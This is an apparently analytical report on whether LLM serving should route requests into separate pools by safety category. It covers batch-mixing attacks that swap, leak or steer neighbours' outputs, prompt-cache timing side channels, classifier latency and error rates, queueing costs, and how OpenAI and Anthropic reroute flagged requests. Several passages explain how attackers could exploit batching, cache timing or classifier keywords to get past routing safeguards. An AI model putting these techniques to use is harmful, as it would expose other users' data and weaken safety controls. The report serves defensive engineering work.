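One version of the attack replaces a neighbour's answer, and another sends the attacker a copy of it. Both work whenever the trigger does. A third version pushes the model's internal values towards a chosen behaviour. Küchler and colleagues tested this steering on three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. With the best settings for each model, it made them repeat the user's prompt in 93 to 100 per cent of cases. It also made all three apologise and decline in every case, compared with 0 to 29 per cent of cases without steering.

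Of these demonstrations, this one comes closest to changing refusals, and it made the models refuse more. An attacker could presumably make them refuse less, although the researchers did not test that. Separate pools would give little protection, because the trigger can accompany any text. To reach safety-sensitive requests, an attacker could attach the trigger to a question about medication, which the router would send to the protected pool.

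Küchler and colleagues propose checking the model file before using it. Their tool numbers the users in a batch and follows the calculation, recording for every value the lowest and highest user numbers whose input could have affected it. An output for user 3 should therefore have 3 as both its lowest and highest number. If the numbers are 3 and 5 instead, the model mixes requests and the tool reports it. Keeping two numbers instead of a full list of users makes the check practical, and it took less than 30 minutes for even the most complex models.

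A clean result covers only the input sizes checked, so an operator has to repeat the check for each version it deploys. The tool also cannot analyse models whose internal sizes depend on the data. Batching each customer's requests separately would stop theft between customers without this analysis, but a small customer rarely has enough simultaneous requests to fill a batch. For most operators, using a trusted copy of the model and checking it once would be cheaper.

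### Shared prompt caches

If customers share a server's cache of processed prompt openings, a fast response reveals that somebody recently sent the same opening. The two requests do not need to run in the same batch, or even at the same time. The leak harms privacy but has no direct effect on refusals.

Caching can make a response start much sooner. *Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) measured the time to the first token for prompts with a shared opening of 2,119 tokens, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a data-centre chip. Caching the opening cut that time from 149.6 milliseconds to 32.8. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) found that this difference grows with longer openings and larger models, and nearly disappears when the server is busy.

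An attacker can use this signal to test guesses. vLLM now matches text in blocks of at least 16 tokens by default, so an attacker trying to reconstruct free text would have to guess 16 tokens at once. But many business prompts follow a template, such as a request for the transactions of a numbered account. Addagada points out that an attacker who knows the template needs only one request to test whether a particular account number is in the cache.

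Sorting by safety category would not prevent this, even if each pool had its own cache. The attacker has to copy the opening of the victim's prompt to get a match, so a classifier would tend to send both prompts to the same pool. The usual fix is to isolate the cache by customer. The server adds a secret value for each customer to the key it uses to look up cached text, so one customer's guesses never match another's entries. vLLM offers this as an option but shares the cache by default.

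Fully isolating each customer's cache slows the service, because the system has to process common prompt openings again for each customer. In *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, Chu, Lin and colleagues (2025) present SafeKV, a system that isolates only cache entries containing private information. In long conversations, full isolation increased the time to the first token by 50 per cent for a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model and by 118 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, compared with sharing everything. With SafeKV, the increases were 12 and 34 per cent.

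SafeKV is the working system most similar to composition-aware routing, since it classifies text and separates the sensitive part. Its task is easier in one respect, because it treats every new entry as private and classifies it in the background, so requests do not have to wait for a label as they would at a router. SafeKV also uses "sensitive" to mean private, which would include a recipe request containing a home address, while a safety classifier would label that request ordinary.

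Pennas and colleagues rebuilt SafeKV on vLLM and found its background checks much slower than Chu and colleagues had reported. The small language model that handles the harder cases took 2.6 seconds on average, compared with about an eighth of a second in the original tests. In the rebuilt version, it wrote out a structured answer and shared a chip with the main model. Other customers cannot reuse text while it is being checked.

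Pennas and colleagues' own system, which does not classify text, lets customers share a prompt's opening until a second customer reuses it, then stops other customers from reusing anything beyond that point. This reduced latency by up to 30 per cent compared with isolating every user. Both systems left 3 to 4 per cent of prompts unprotected in their tests, and they recommend full isolation where that is too many.

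Addagada suggests sharing the common opening and adding the customer's secret value only where the private text begins. If 2,000 of the 2,119 tokens were common to all customers, this would keep an estimated 93 per cent of the time saved by full sharing. With 1,500 common tokens, it would keep 63 per cent. Addagada calculated these figures from the measured times and has not yet tested the method on a running server.

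Commercial services have moved towards isolating customers from one another. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found caches shared among all users at seven providers, including OpenAI. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025 and found no cache sharing between accounts when customers connected directly.

Cache sharing reappeared at all three when customers connected through OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards requests to many providers under its own account. At Groq, one OpenRouter user's test prompts consistently matched text that another had sent. At OpenAI, 4.8 per cent of test prompts did. The leak stopped when users supplied their own provider accounts. Isolating batches by customer would have the same gap, because a provider could batch a gateway's users together as one customer. Fahey's remedy for the cache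 is for the gateway to pass on a separate identifier for each user and for the provider to isolate by that identifier. This would work for batches too.

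## What separate pools cost in latency, hardware and complexity

Banterhearts Research Lab expects composition-aware routing to add delay and complexity, but it did not measure either. No published test seems to have run the same traffic through one mixed pool and through pools split by safety category, so the overhead has to be estimated from its parts. Labelling a request before it reaches the model usually takes tens of milliseconds. The extra hardware is small for a large fleet but can reach 10 per cent for a fleet of ten servers. Labelling errors may matter more than the delay or the hardware, because at plausible error rates, strict separation can surround sensitive requests with more jailbreaks than random mixing does.

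### What the lab's latency table compares

The lab's published response times compare running a request alone with running it in a shared batch. They don't measure how much delay routing would add, because routed requests would normally share a batch whichever pool they were sent to.

The rows also cover different prompts. The averages for solo runs and for jailbreak batches include 485 knowledge and reasoning questions, which have short answers, as well as the 468 safety prompts. The other rows cover the safety prompts only. That leaves one fair comparison with solo runs:

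| Model | Alone | With seven jailbreak fillers | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1.2 billion | 406 ms | 663 ms | 64% |
| Llama 3.2, 3.2 billion | 1,977 ms | 2,172 ms | 10% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 627 ms | 828 ms | 32% |

The lab's summary compares the solo average with an average over all four kinds of batch, which makes the smallest model's slowdown look like 92 per cent instead of 64. Jailbreak batches also ran faster than benign ones, which the short-answer questions explain more simply than the lab's suggestion that more of the jailbreak runs had missed their fillers.

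The rows for benign, mixed and refusal-inducing fillers cover the same 468 prompts, and within each model their averages differ by at most 4 per cent. The content of neighbouring requests therefore had little effect on speed. A protected pool could still be faster if it had so little traffic that requests often ran alone, but the operator would be paying for mostly idle servers.

### How long a label takes

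The classifier must label a request before the router can add it to a batch, so classification time adds directly to the wait for the first token. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes the same constraint at Uber, where a guard has to approve each request before a customer-facing agent may act on it. According to *COGNIT-Guard* (2026), services typically allow less than 50 milliseconds for such checks.

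Small classifiers meet that limit easily. *ComplianceGate* (Dey, 2026) used a 134-million-parameter classifier to sort financial queries by difficulty and by whether they contained personal data, which took 7 milliseconds. The classifier reads only the first 128 tokens, so a similar one for jailbreaks would miss an attempt that came after a long harmless opening.

Guard models, which are language models trained to judge safety, are larger and slower. *RealGuard* (2026) reports latencies of 29 milliseconds for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 and 62 milliseconds for the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4. Roblox Guard took 244 milliseconds, probably because it writes about 54 tokens for each verdict, while the Llama Guards write about three. *Protect* (2025) avoids some of that wait by giving the label, which is all a router needs, before the explanation. The label takes a median of 65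 milliseconds for text.

These are times under favourable conditions. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *vLLM Semantic Router*, ran three classifiers side by side on one data-centre chip, to detect a prompt's subject, jailbreaks and personal data. Longer prompts and simultaneous requests both slowed them down a great deal:

| Prompt length | One request at a time | 20 requests at once |
|---|---|---|
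| 512 tokens | 19 ms | 142 ms |
| 4,096 tokens | 51 ms | 521 ms |
| 32,768 tokens | 756 ms | 9,872 ms |

These figures are medians, and the slowest requests wait longer. The light guard in *Reflex-Guard* (2026) took a median of 41 milliseconds on an older chip, but 1 per cent of requests took more than about 326 milliseconds. Once the labels are ready, choosing a destination takes under half a millisecond, even with 100 routing rules, according to Liu and colleagues. A provider that already classifies requests before dispatching them would therefore add almost no delay by routing on the result.

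Whether 50 milliseconds matters depends on the product. A 300-token answer at 19.4 milliseconds a step takes 5.8 seconds, so the delay adds less than 1 per cent. It is a larger share of the wait for the first token. In Addagada's caching test, another 50 milliseconds would have added a third to that wait without caching and more than doubled it with caching. A person typing into a chat window would hardly notice the delay, but a software agent that makes 40 model calls in a row would lose two seconds.

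The classifier also needs hardware. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports that one GPU running Llama Guard 4 on a large batch averaged 7.4 milliseconds per prompt, or about 134 prompts a second. The 32-slot server that Zhao and colleagues timed would finish about 5.5 requests a second, so one classifier GPU could label the traffic for 24 of those servers, or 12 if it were kept half idle to avoid queues. If each server had one GPU, the classifier would add roughly 4 to 8 per cent to the hardware, and proportionally less if each server had several.

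### Running the classifier alongside prefill

An operator could try to avoid the delay by starting prefill while the classifier runs. But if the prefill pass includes other requests, the prompt is already sharing a batch when the model generates its first token, which often determines whether it refuses.

Probes, which read the main model's internal values instead of running a separate model, add the least latency of any classifier but have the same drawback. A probe that shares the main model's pass produces its label only after that model has processed the prompt. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports that such a probe adds 4 milliseconds, compared with 26 for a probe that runs separately and 50 to 90 for guard models on the same consumer GPU.

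One way to avoid this would be to prefill each prompt separately, as CoRun does, label it with a probe, and then send it to a pool for decoding. Services that use different GPUs for prefill and decode already transfer requests between the two stages, and *Queueing, Predictions, and LLMs* (2025) notes that moving the key-value cache takes memory and communication time. Prefilling short prompts one at a time would also waste some computing power. Nobody appears to have built a system like this to sort requests by safety category.

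A guard that reads the answer instead of the prompt avoids the problem. The guard in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) checks each token while the main model computes the next, so it delays the answer only if its step takes longer than the main model's. With 64 answers in progress, its step took 23.7 milliseconds, so it would delay each token by about 4 milliseconds on a server with 19.4-millisecond steps. Such a guard can't be used to assign requests to batches, but it can catch an unsafe answer whether the cause was the prompt, a rounding error or another request in the batch.

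### Why small pools wait longer

Splitting servers into pools means that a request can wait in one pool while a server in another sits idle. Queueing theory gives the size of this effect for a simple case, in which requests arrive at random, their service times vary exponentially, and each server handles one at a time. The mean wait, measured in average service times, is

C / (s − a)

where s is the number of servers, a is the average number busy, and C is the chance that an arriving request finds them all busy. With ten servers at 80 per cent load, a is 8 and C is 0.41, so the wait is 0.41/2, or about 0.20.

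Suppose 10 per cent of the traffic is sensitive and gets its own server. That server is also busy 80 per cent of the time, but no other server can take a request that arrives while it is working. The probability that a request has to wait, C, is then 0.8, and the average wait is 0.8/0.2, or 4.0 times the average service time.

| Arrangement | Servers | Wait, sensitive | Wait, others |
|---|---|---|---|
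| All shared | 10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| One reserved, nine for the rest | 10 | 4.0 | 0.24 |
| Two reserved, eight for the rest | 10 | 0.19 | 0.88 |
| Two reserved, nine for the rest | 11 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| All shared | 11 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

A second reserved server solves the problem for sensitive requests, but it requires either an eleventh server, which is 10 per cent more hardware, or a much longer wait for everyone else. The eleventh server would help more in a shared pool. Separation works better in larger fleets. In a fleet of 100, reserving a tenth of the servers gives sensitive traffic ten servers and a wait of 0.20, with no extra hardware.

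A small pool is also easier to overload. The single reserved server reaches its limit if sensitive traffic grows by a quarter, an increase equal to only 2.5 per cent of the service's total traffic. An attacker could cause that increase with harmless questions about overdoses, whereas overloading the shared fleet would take ten times as much extra traffic. *Robust Batch-Level Query Routing for Large Language Models* (Markovic-Voronov, Behdin and colleagues, 2026) reports a related weakness in routers that choose a model for each request separately. These routers often fail to control costs when an adversary skews the mix of requests. Assigning a whole batch of requests together gave results up to 24 per cent better.

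The 4.0 figure is too high for a server that batches requests. *inference-fleet-sim* (2026) calculates that an 80-gigabyte A100 GPU has memory for 128 requests of 8,192 tokens at once, or 16 requests of 65,536 tokens. A new request can join at the next step if a slot is free. If each of 32 slots is treated as a server that is busy 80 per cent of the time, the mean wait is about 0.025 service times. For a 5.8-second answer, that is a wait of 0.15 seconds, compared with 23 seconds in the one-at-a-time model.

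This correction is rough, because steps take longer as more slots fill. But it means that a small pool of batching servers mostly adds expense rather than waiting time, because each step reads the whole model no matter how few requests share it.

### Idle servers and lost cache

The closest measured comparison of separate and shared pools divides requests by urgency. In *Serving Models, Fast and Slow*, Jaiswal, Jain and colleagues (2025) replayed a day of Microsoft's traffic in a simulator, with four models and 20 copies of each per region. One arrangement kept 16 copies for interactive requests and 4 for background jobs, and the other let both kinds share all 20. Over the day, sharing used 52 fewer machine-hours in a region, on machines with eight GPUs each. The 95th-percentile wait for the first token was the same or slightly shorter with sharing.

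Separation by safety category would probably waste less than this. Background jobs can wait for hours and fill the quiet periods, but sensitive and ordinary questions arrive at much the same times of day, so sharing a pool smooths out less of the variation in demand. However, an operator could not enlarge a protected pool quickly during a burst, because loading a model onto a new machine takes about 10 minutes, or two hours if the weights have to come from another region, according to Jaiswal and colleagues.

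For a service with little sensitive traffic, almost all of a dedicated pool could sit idle. In a test lasting nearly four hours, *ModelLess* (2026) compared a quiet online service running alone on an eight-GPU machine with one whose GPUs ran another workload between requests. Logged computation took up 1.0 per cent of GPU time when the service ran alone and 51.5 per cent when it shared the GPUs. The two workloads took turns, so their requests were not batched together. For about 1.5 per cent of the test, neither workload held the GPUs. Two safety pools could share machines in the same way, although an urgent request might have to wait for a handover.

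*Dual-Pool Token-Budget Routing for Cost-Efficient and Reliable LLM Serving* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that splitting requests by length cut GPU-hours by 31 to 42 per cent. Between 80 and 95 per cent of requests are short, but a server that must also accept very long ones reserves so much memory for each request that it can run far fewer at a time. Splitting by safety category offers no such gain, because a question about paracetamol needs about as much memory as a request for a cake recipe. If throughput per server is the same in every pool, splitting never reduces the number of servers needed and can increase it. For example, if the whole service needs ten servers and 15 per cent of its traffic is sensitive, the two pools need 1.5 and 8.5 servers, which round up to 2 and 9, or 11 in total.

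Length-based pools can also share load. The dispatcher in *Token-Budget-Aware Pool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) sends a request to the other pool when the queue for its assigned pool grows too long, because a rigid split causes delays during bursts even when the fleet has spare capacity. Strict safety pools could not do this. A looser design could confine jailbreak-like requests to, say, one server in ten, let ordinary requests use that server's spare capacity, and let sensitive requests use the other nine. Every server would stay busy, and waits for ordinary and sensitive requests should stay close to those in a fully shared fleet.

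Separate pools would also reuse less cached text. The loss should be smaller than in the tests by Chu and colleagues, because two or three pools split the cache into far fewer parts than isolating every customer does. The more likely problem is that a conversation changes category partway through. If the fifth message is the first to mention an overdose and the router moves the conversation to another pool, the new server has to process all the earlier messages again. Reprocessing a history as long as the 2,119-token opening in Addagada's test would add about 117 milliseconds.

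### When the labels are wrong

Suppose a service handles a million requests, of which 5,000 are jailbreak attempts. Its classifier catches 97.5 per cent of the jailbreaks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else. That is good performance. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* reports 97.5 per cent as the lowest catch rate for WildGuard, one of the better open guard models, at the same false-alarm rate. The router would send 4,875 jailbreaks and 9,950 other requests to the jailbreak pool, so about two-thirds of the requests in that pool would be misrouted.

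Sensitive requests would be over-represented among those mistakes. In its comparison of earlier guards, *COGNIT-Guard* lists a false-alarm rate of 4.8 per cent for one family on XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that sound harmful. At that rate, 960 of the 20,000 sensitive requests would land in the jailbreak pool, where a third of the other requests would be jailbreaks, compared with 0.5 per cent in ordinary mixed traffic.

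The 125 missed jailbreaks also matter, particularly if they resemble sensitive questions closely enough to enter the protected pool. The table shows results for all 20,000 sensitive requests, including those the router labels correctly.

| Arrangement | Average share of neighbours that are jailbreaks | Chance of at least one in a batch of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything mixed | 0.5% | 14% |
| Strict pools, missed jailbreaks treated as ordinary | 1.6% | 5% |
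| Strict pools, missed jailbreaks treated as sensitive | 2.2% | 22% |
| Jailbreak-like requests confined to a tenth of servers, with ordinary requests as filler | 0.25% | 4% |

If harm grows with the number of jailbreaks in the batch, strict pools make matters worse under these assumptions. If a single jailbreak is enough, they help only when the missed ones stay out of the protected pool. Leaving missed jailbreaks aside, strict pools lower the average share only if

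e · π < f

where e is the proportion of sensitive requests mistaken for jailbreaks, π is the proportion of the jailbreak pool that really is jailbreaks, and f is their proportion of all traffic. Here e · π is 0.048 × 0.33, or about 0.016, which is three times f. The looser design does better on both measures because ordinary requests dilute the jailbreaks that a misplaced question would meet.

A weaker classifier would do more damage. The classifier ShieldGemma caught 80 to 95 per cent of harmful prompts when its threshold was set to flag 1 per cent of ordinary harmless instructions. When the threshold was set to flag 1 per cent of harmless prompts like those in XSTest, it caught only 15 to 31 per cent.

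With strict safety pools, the operator has no obviously safe place to send a request when its classification is uncertain. The request may be a jailbreak that would endanger the protected pool, or a sensitive question that would be at risk in the jailbreak pool. The operator has the same difficulty when a label arrives late. Dey, by contrast, could send any query classified with less than 80 per cent confidence to the local servers, because keeping an impersonal query local does no harm.

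Results from routers that choose between models are discouraging. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin, 2026) tested five routers that save money by sending easier requests to a weaker model. Given harmful prompts from AdvBench, three open-source routers sent only 4, 8 and 48 per cent to the stronger model, and two commercial ones on Amazon Bedrock sent 69.3 and 10 per cent. In one pairing, every attack succeeded against the weaker model, Mistral-7B, while the stronger model, GPT-4o, resisted the plain harmful requests and one of the two attack methods.

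That failure would be less serious in composition-aware routing, since every pool runs the same model and a wrong label changes only which other requests share the pool. A result from Kassem and colleagues applies more directly. When they added mathematical or coding keywords to other kinds of request, the routing decision changed 98 per cent of the time on average. An attacker who learned which words a safety classifier responds to might be able to choose a pool in the same way.

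Routers also tend to look better in testing than they would in service. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) tested a safety router on categories of request missing from its training data. In 82 to 91 per cent of the sets of models tested, the router sent all of those requests to the model an operator would have picked without a router. An operator would also need to test a composition-aware router on unfamiliar attacks, since attackers keep inventing new ones.

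### The work of keeping it running

Separate pools take engineering time, which no study has quantified. The operator has to decide what happens when the classifier fails or a pool fills up, and whether a conversation keeps its first label. Updating the classifier changes how much traffic each pool receives, so the operator also has to resize the pools.

The classifier needs constant maintenance. Pal and colleagues first ran their guard in shadow mode, where it monitored live traffic without blocking anything, and they revise its lists of allowed and forbidden requests as the product and the attacks change. On their benchmark, it wrongly approved 4.7 per cent of the requests and responses it should have stopped, compared with 25.0 per cent for a generic guard. Much of that improvement came from tailoring the guard to one agent's exact purpose, which is not possible for a general chat service.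 Batch-invariant kernels also slow responses, but they need no classifier.

### Sorting people by what they ask

Many providers already classify what customers write, which is the obvious reply to Banterhearts Research Lab's concern about privacy. *The Workload-Router-Pool Architecture for LLM Inference Optimization* (2026) describes the vLLM project's design, in which one classifier marks every incoming request as safe or unsafe and a second sorts the unsafe ones into nine kinds of hazard.

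That reply is only partly convincing, because existing classifiers mostly look for requests to block, whereas a protected pool also has to label people who have done nothing wrong, such as someone asking about self-harm or a medication. The label may also outlast the request. The router that Liu, Chen and colleagues describe records each classifier result and routing decision in its traces, which helps engineers find faults but also builds a history of who asked about what. If the pools ran at noticeably different speeds, response times might reveal the label to an outsider.

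An operator can limit this by deleting labels once a request finishes and keeping only daily totals. It could also avoid labelling sensitive questions by separating only jailbreak-like requests. But without that label, it could not safely dilute the jailbreak pool with ordinary requests. For the 960 people whose questions the classifier mistook for jailbreaks, a third of the requests processed alongside theirs would again be jailbreaks.

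## What deployed services show

OpenAI and Anthropic already classify live requests. In the systems they have described, a request flagged as sensitive or risky goes to another model, waits for an extra check or gets no answer. None of these systems changes only which requests a model processes together, so they provide no evidence about δ, the extra harm caused by the content of other requests in the same batch. They do show that a provider can label traffic on a very large scale, and they also show how wrong labels affect users.

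### Sensitive conversations in ChatGPT

In September 2025, OpenAI said it would soon send some sensitive ChatGPT conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, regardless of which model the user had chosen. It gave as its reason that reasoning models had followed safety guidelines more consistently and resisted adversarial prompts better in its tests. ChatGPT already had a router that chose between fast models and reasoning models, which the new rule could use.

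OpenAI was testing the system on live traffic by the end of the month. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the router decided message by message, that any switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. Users who did not ask got no notice, according to The Decoder. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* describes the anger of paying customers who had picked one model but got answers from another when a conversation turned to emotional or legal matters.

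OpenAI has not published how much delay the switch added, but speed was its stated reason for changing the system. In the 17 September 2025 entry of its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged complaints that GPT-5 Thinking took too long to answer. On 3 October, it updated a faster model, GPT-5 Instant, which it said now handled these conversations just as well. The router would now send them to GPT-5 Instant when someone had selected a non-reasoning model or the automatic setting. This change came about a month after OpenAI announced the original arrangement. Most of the original delay presumably came from using the slower model, which composition-aware routing would not require.

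OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives results for the updated GPT-5. Clinicians compared the model's answers with GPT-4o's on difficult conversations, and OpenAI used an automated test to compare it with the previous GPT-5.

| Topic | Estimated share of all messages | Fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o | Automated test score, previous and updated GPT-5 |
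|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 0.01% | 39% | 27% and 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.05% | 52% | 77% and 91% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 0.03% | 42% | 50% and 97% |

The comparison with GPT-4o comes closest to measuring what rerouting did for GPT-4o users. It compares two models on chosen conversations, so the results would be much the same whatever else the servers were processing. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

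OpenAI estimates a larger improvement in live traffic, with 65 to 80 per cent fewer undesired answers. The difference is not evidence of routing's effect, because the live figures use the August version of GPT-5 as their baseline instead of GPT-4o, they cover different conversations, and OpenAI attributes them mainly to the model update.

Together the three topics make up at most 0.09 per cent of messages. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, more than nine-tenths of the traffic in a protected pool would be there by mistake. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of the real cases. A false alarm does limited harm when it sends someone to a capable model, but in a protected pool it takes up reserved capacity.

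By 2026, OpenAI was putting more of its effort into the default model. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes training ChatGPT to notice risk that builds gradually, and giving it short, temporary notes on worrying things the user said in earlier conversations. In tests spanning several conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default, improved by 39 per cent in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52 per cent in cases of harm to others. The announcement does not mention routing, and neither do the release notes for late September and October 2026, when ChatGPT moved to GPT-6. OpenAI may still be rerouting some conversations, since it has not announced an end to the practice.

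This later work also suggests that a router that reads one message at a time may miss some sensitive requests. A question about paracetamol may look ordinary on its own but not alongside what the same person wrote last week. To catch such cases, a classifier would need the person's history as well as the prompt, which would make it slower and more intrusive.

### High-risk cybersecurity and biology requests

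Requests about hacking or dangerous biology raise the opposite concern, that the model will be too capable. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes classifiers that looked for suspicious activity in Codex, its coding tool, and moved high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic but gave no error rate. The classifiers were bound to be wrong at times because a request to find vulnerabilities in code could come from its owner or from an attacker, as OpenAI noted when it launched the scheme in February 2026. Developers could report a mistake or regain access by verifying their identity.

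At first, only a test version of one Codex program told users when the service switched them to another model. In the forum thread *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a developer describes a session that suddenly became slower and felt different. The developer turned on detailed logs and found GPT-5.2 answering. According to a follow-up, the switching came back even after identity verification.

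With GPT-5.6, OpenAI made the intervention visible. In a help page published around the launch, OpenAI explains that an automated check may delay an answer, and that the user can wait or retry on a faster, less capable model. After a run of risky requests, the check can temporarily apply to everything the account sends, even on unrelated subjects. OpenAI reports that the cybersecurity safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, and acknowledges that they can get in the way of harmless users. The checks now cover ChatGPT, Codex and the API. In *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, OpenAI tells people whose legitimate requests are repeatedly blocked to contact support.

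OpenAI suspends access to its specialist security models, GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber, when suspicious activity passes a threshold. Customers who think this is a mistake can appeal before the seven-day suspension ends, according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*. If a business does not send OpenAI a separate identifier for each user, one user's activity can cut off the whole organisation. This effect on other users comes from account rules, not from the model's calculations.

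Suspending accounts would also address flooding more directly than separating requests. An attacker who sends hundreds of jailbreak attempts a minute from one account is easy to notice, and closing that account removes its requests from every batch without sorting anyone else's. However, the published thresholds concern cybersecurity, and an attacker could spread the traffic over many accounts.

Anthropic's system is the most openly described of these. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the company runs classifiers on every request to its Claude Fable models. They flag offensive hacking techniques, a large fraction of biology questions that could serve good or bad ends, and a narrow set of tasks in developing advanced AI models. Claude Opus 4.8 answers the flagged cybersecurity requests, and Opus 5 the others. Anthropic blocks outright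 any attempts to extract the model's reasoning.

The user sees a notice, and the conversation stays on Opus until they switch back. Anthropic says the safeguards are intentionally broad and advises against using Fable for professional biology research for now. It invites reports of mistaken blocks but publishes no false-positive rate. The classifiers also check files, search results and anything else given to the model, so a web page can trigger a switch even if the user's own message would not.

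A wrong label can also cost the customer money, because Anthropic charges for some refusals even when Fable has produced no output. Anthropic says these charges are meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and it limits them to the categories with the lowest false-positive rates. After a switch from Fable to Opus, Opus cannot reuse text that Fable cached, so Anthropic credits the customer for the extra processing.

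These systems are only partial evidence that the necessary classification is practical. Anthropic can block a request after Fable has started answering, which would be too late for a composition-aware router. ChatGPT's router is a better precedent because it must choose a model before any answer begins.

### Flagged requests gain new neighbours

Moving a request to another model usually also changes which requests it is batched with, so fallbacks may cause the mixing that composition-aware routing is meant to prevent. When Anthropic moves a flagged hacking request to Opus 4.8, the request may share a batch with those of people who chose Opus for ordinary work. Similarly, in February 2026 OpenAI was sending suspicious Codex traffic to GPT-5.2 while that model was also serving paid ChatGPT users. If risky requests weakened refusals for others in the same batch, these schemes would shift the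 risk from the stronger model's users to the weaker model's users. Neither company says whether fallback traffic has its own servers, so their routing is at most a hint that they do not consider such mixing dangerous.

ChatGPT's rerouting could have grouped messages about distress together, much as a protected pool would. The Decoder reports that users identified a variant called "gpt-5-chat-safety" among the models that answered them. If that variant ran on its own servers, those messages would have shared batches mainly with one another.

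Unlike strict safety pools, changing the model also gives the operator a sensible default when the classifier is unsure. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a planned age-estimation system that would give users of uncertain age the under-18 version of ChatGPT. An adult would find this irritating but could verify their age.

Users would have more trouble noticing mistakes in composition-aware routing than in routing between different models. The Codex developer could see the wrong model's name in the logs. If every pool ran the same model, the logs would contain the expected name, so a person whose medication question was grouped with jailbreak attempts could not find out unless the operator also disclosed the pool.

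### When requests reach the wrong servers

The best-documented failure of separate pools involves Claude Sonnet 4, whose servers Anthropic had divided by context length. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that on 5 August 2025, a bug began sending about 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for prompts of up to a million tokens. Those requests got worse answers. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change sent more short requests to those servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests.

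Some users had requests misrouted repeatedly because the routing was "sticky", meaning that follow-up requests tended to go to the same server as the first. About 30 per cent of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message misrouted during the incident. A small error rate can affect many users when each sends many requests. Even if every request had been routed independently at the initial error rate of 0.8 per cent, someone who sent 45 requests would have had about a 30 per cent chance of at least one being misrouted.

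Users began complaining in early August, but their reports were hard to distinguish from the usual complaints, and Anthropic did not start investigating until late that month. It deployed a fix on 4 September, 30 days after the bug appeared, and finished rolling it out to its own platforms and Google Cloud on 16 September. Its tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read, and two other bugs were causing different symptoms at the same time. Anthropic has since said it will run quality tests continuously on its production systems.

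Safety pools should be less vulnerable to this particular fault as long as the operator keeps the same server settings in both pools. But engineers might update one pool before the other, or tune them differently because jailbreak prompts tend to be long. A fault confined to the sensitive pool could also take longer to find than Anthropic's did, because so few messages would reveal it and there would be good reasons to restrict who reads them. If routing were sticky, a conversation mislabelled at its first message could stay in the jailbreak pool to the end.

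Another of Anthropic's bugs did depend on batch size. On Google's TPU chips, its software used a fast approximate method to find the most probable next tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, this method returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token. A bug like this could discard the token that begins a refusal even when it was far more probable than any other, whereas rounding can flip a refusal only when two tokens are nearly tied. Anthropic reports no effect on refusals, and fixed the problem by switching to an exact method. Nothing in its account suggests that the content of neighbouring requests played a part, so separating requests by category would not have helped.

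When servers are divided into groups, one group can also run out of capacity. OpenAI (2026) reported that on 10 February 2026, demand exceeded what one group of GPT-5.2 servers could handle, and paid ChatGPT users saw elevated error rates for about 105 minutes. Engineers moved in compatible servers from elsewhere but also briefly assigned some incompatible ones, which caused a second, smaller disruption. OpenAI does not link the shortage to safety rerouting. Using identical servers in every safety pool would at least avoid the compatibility problem, provided the operator was willing to break the separation in an emergency.

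### What providers disclose about batching

Providers do separate traffic for other reasons. Anthropic has separate pools for different context lengths. According to its release notes for autumn 2026, OpenAI limits which models can run in the United Arab Emirates and offers a faster service tier for GPT-6 Astra with a $500-a-month plan. Anthropic also runs Claude on three families of chips, so two customers can get different rounding for the same prompt even without any effect from batching.

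OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts of these systems do not mention separating one model's traffic by safety category or logging which requests shared a batch. This is weak evidence that neither company does so. Anthropic says it does not usually publish this much technical detail about its infrastructure, and a company that isolated jailbreak attempts would have reason not to disclose this, since attackers could use the information to evade the sorting. Even customers affected by a safeguard may learn little about it. In the OpenAI forum thread *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, the official reply said that access to some models could depend on account activity and that the company could give no further details of the checks.

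## What evidence would justify separate routing

No provider appears to have published a measurement of δ on its own servers, so an operator considering separate pools would have to measure for itself how many unsafe answers separation prevents, how much latency it adds, and whether a change that adds less latency would prevent the same answers. Under good conditions, a refusal experiment needs about 39,000 pairs of runs to detect a 0.1-point effect. For many systems, a simpler test that compares output bits could rule out an effect of that size with about 3,000.

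### The decision rule

Separation is worthwhile if

N · s · δ · h > D + W + E + U

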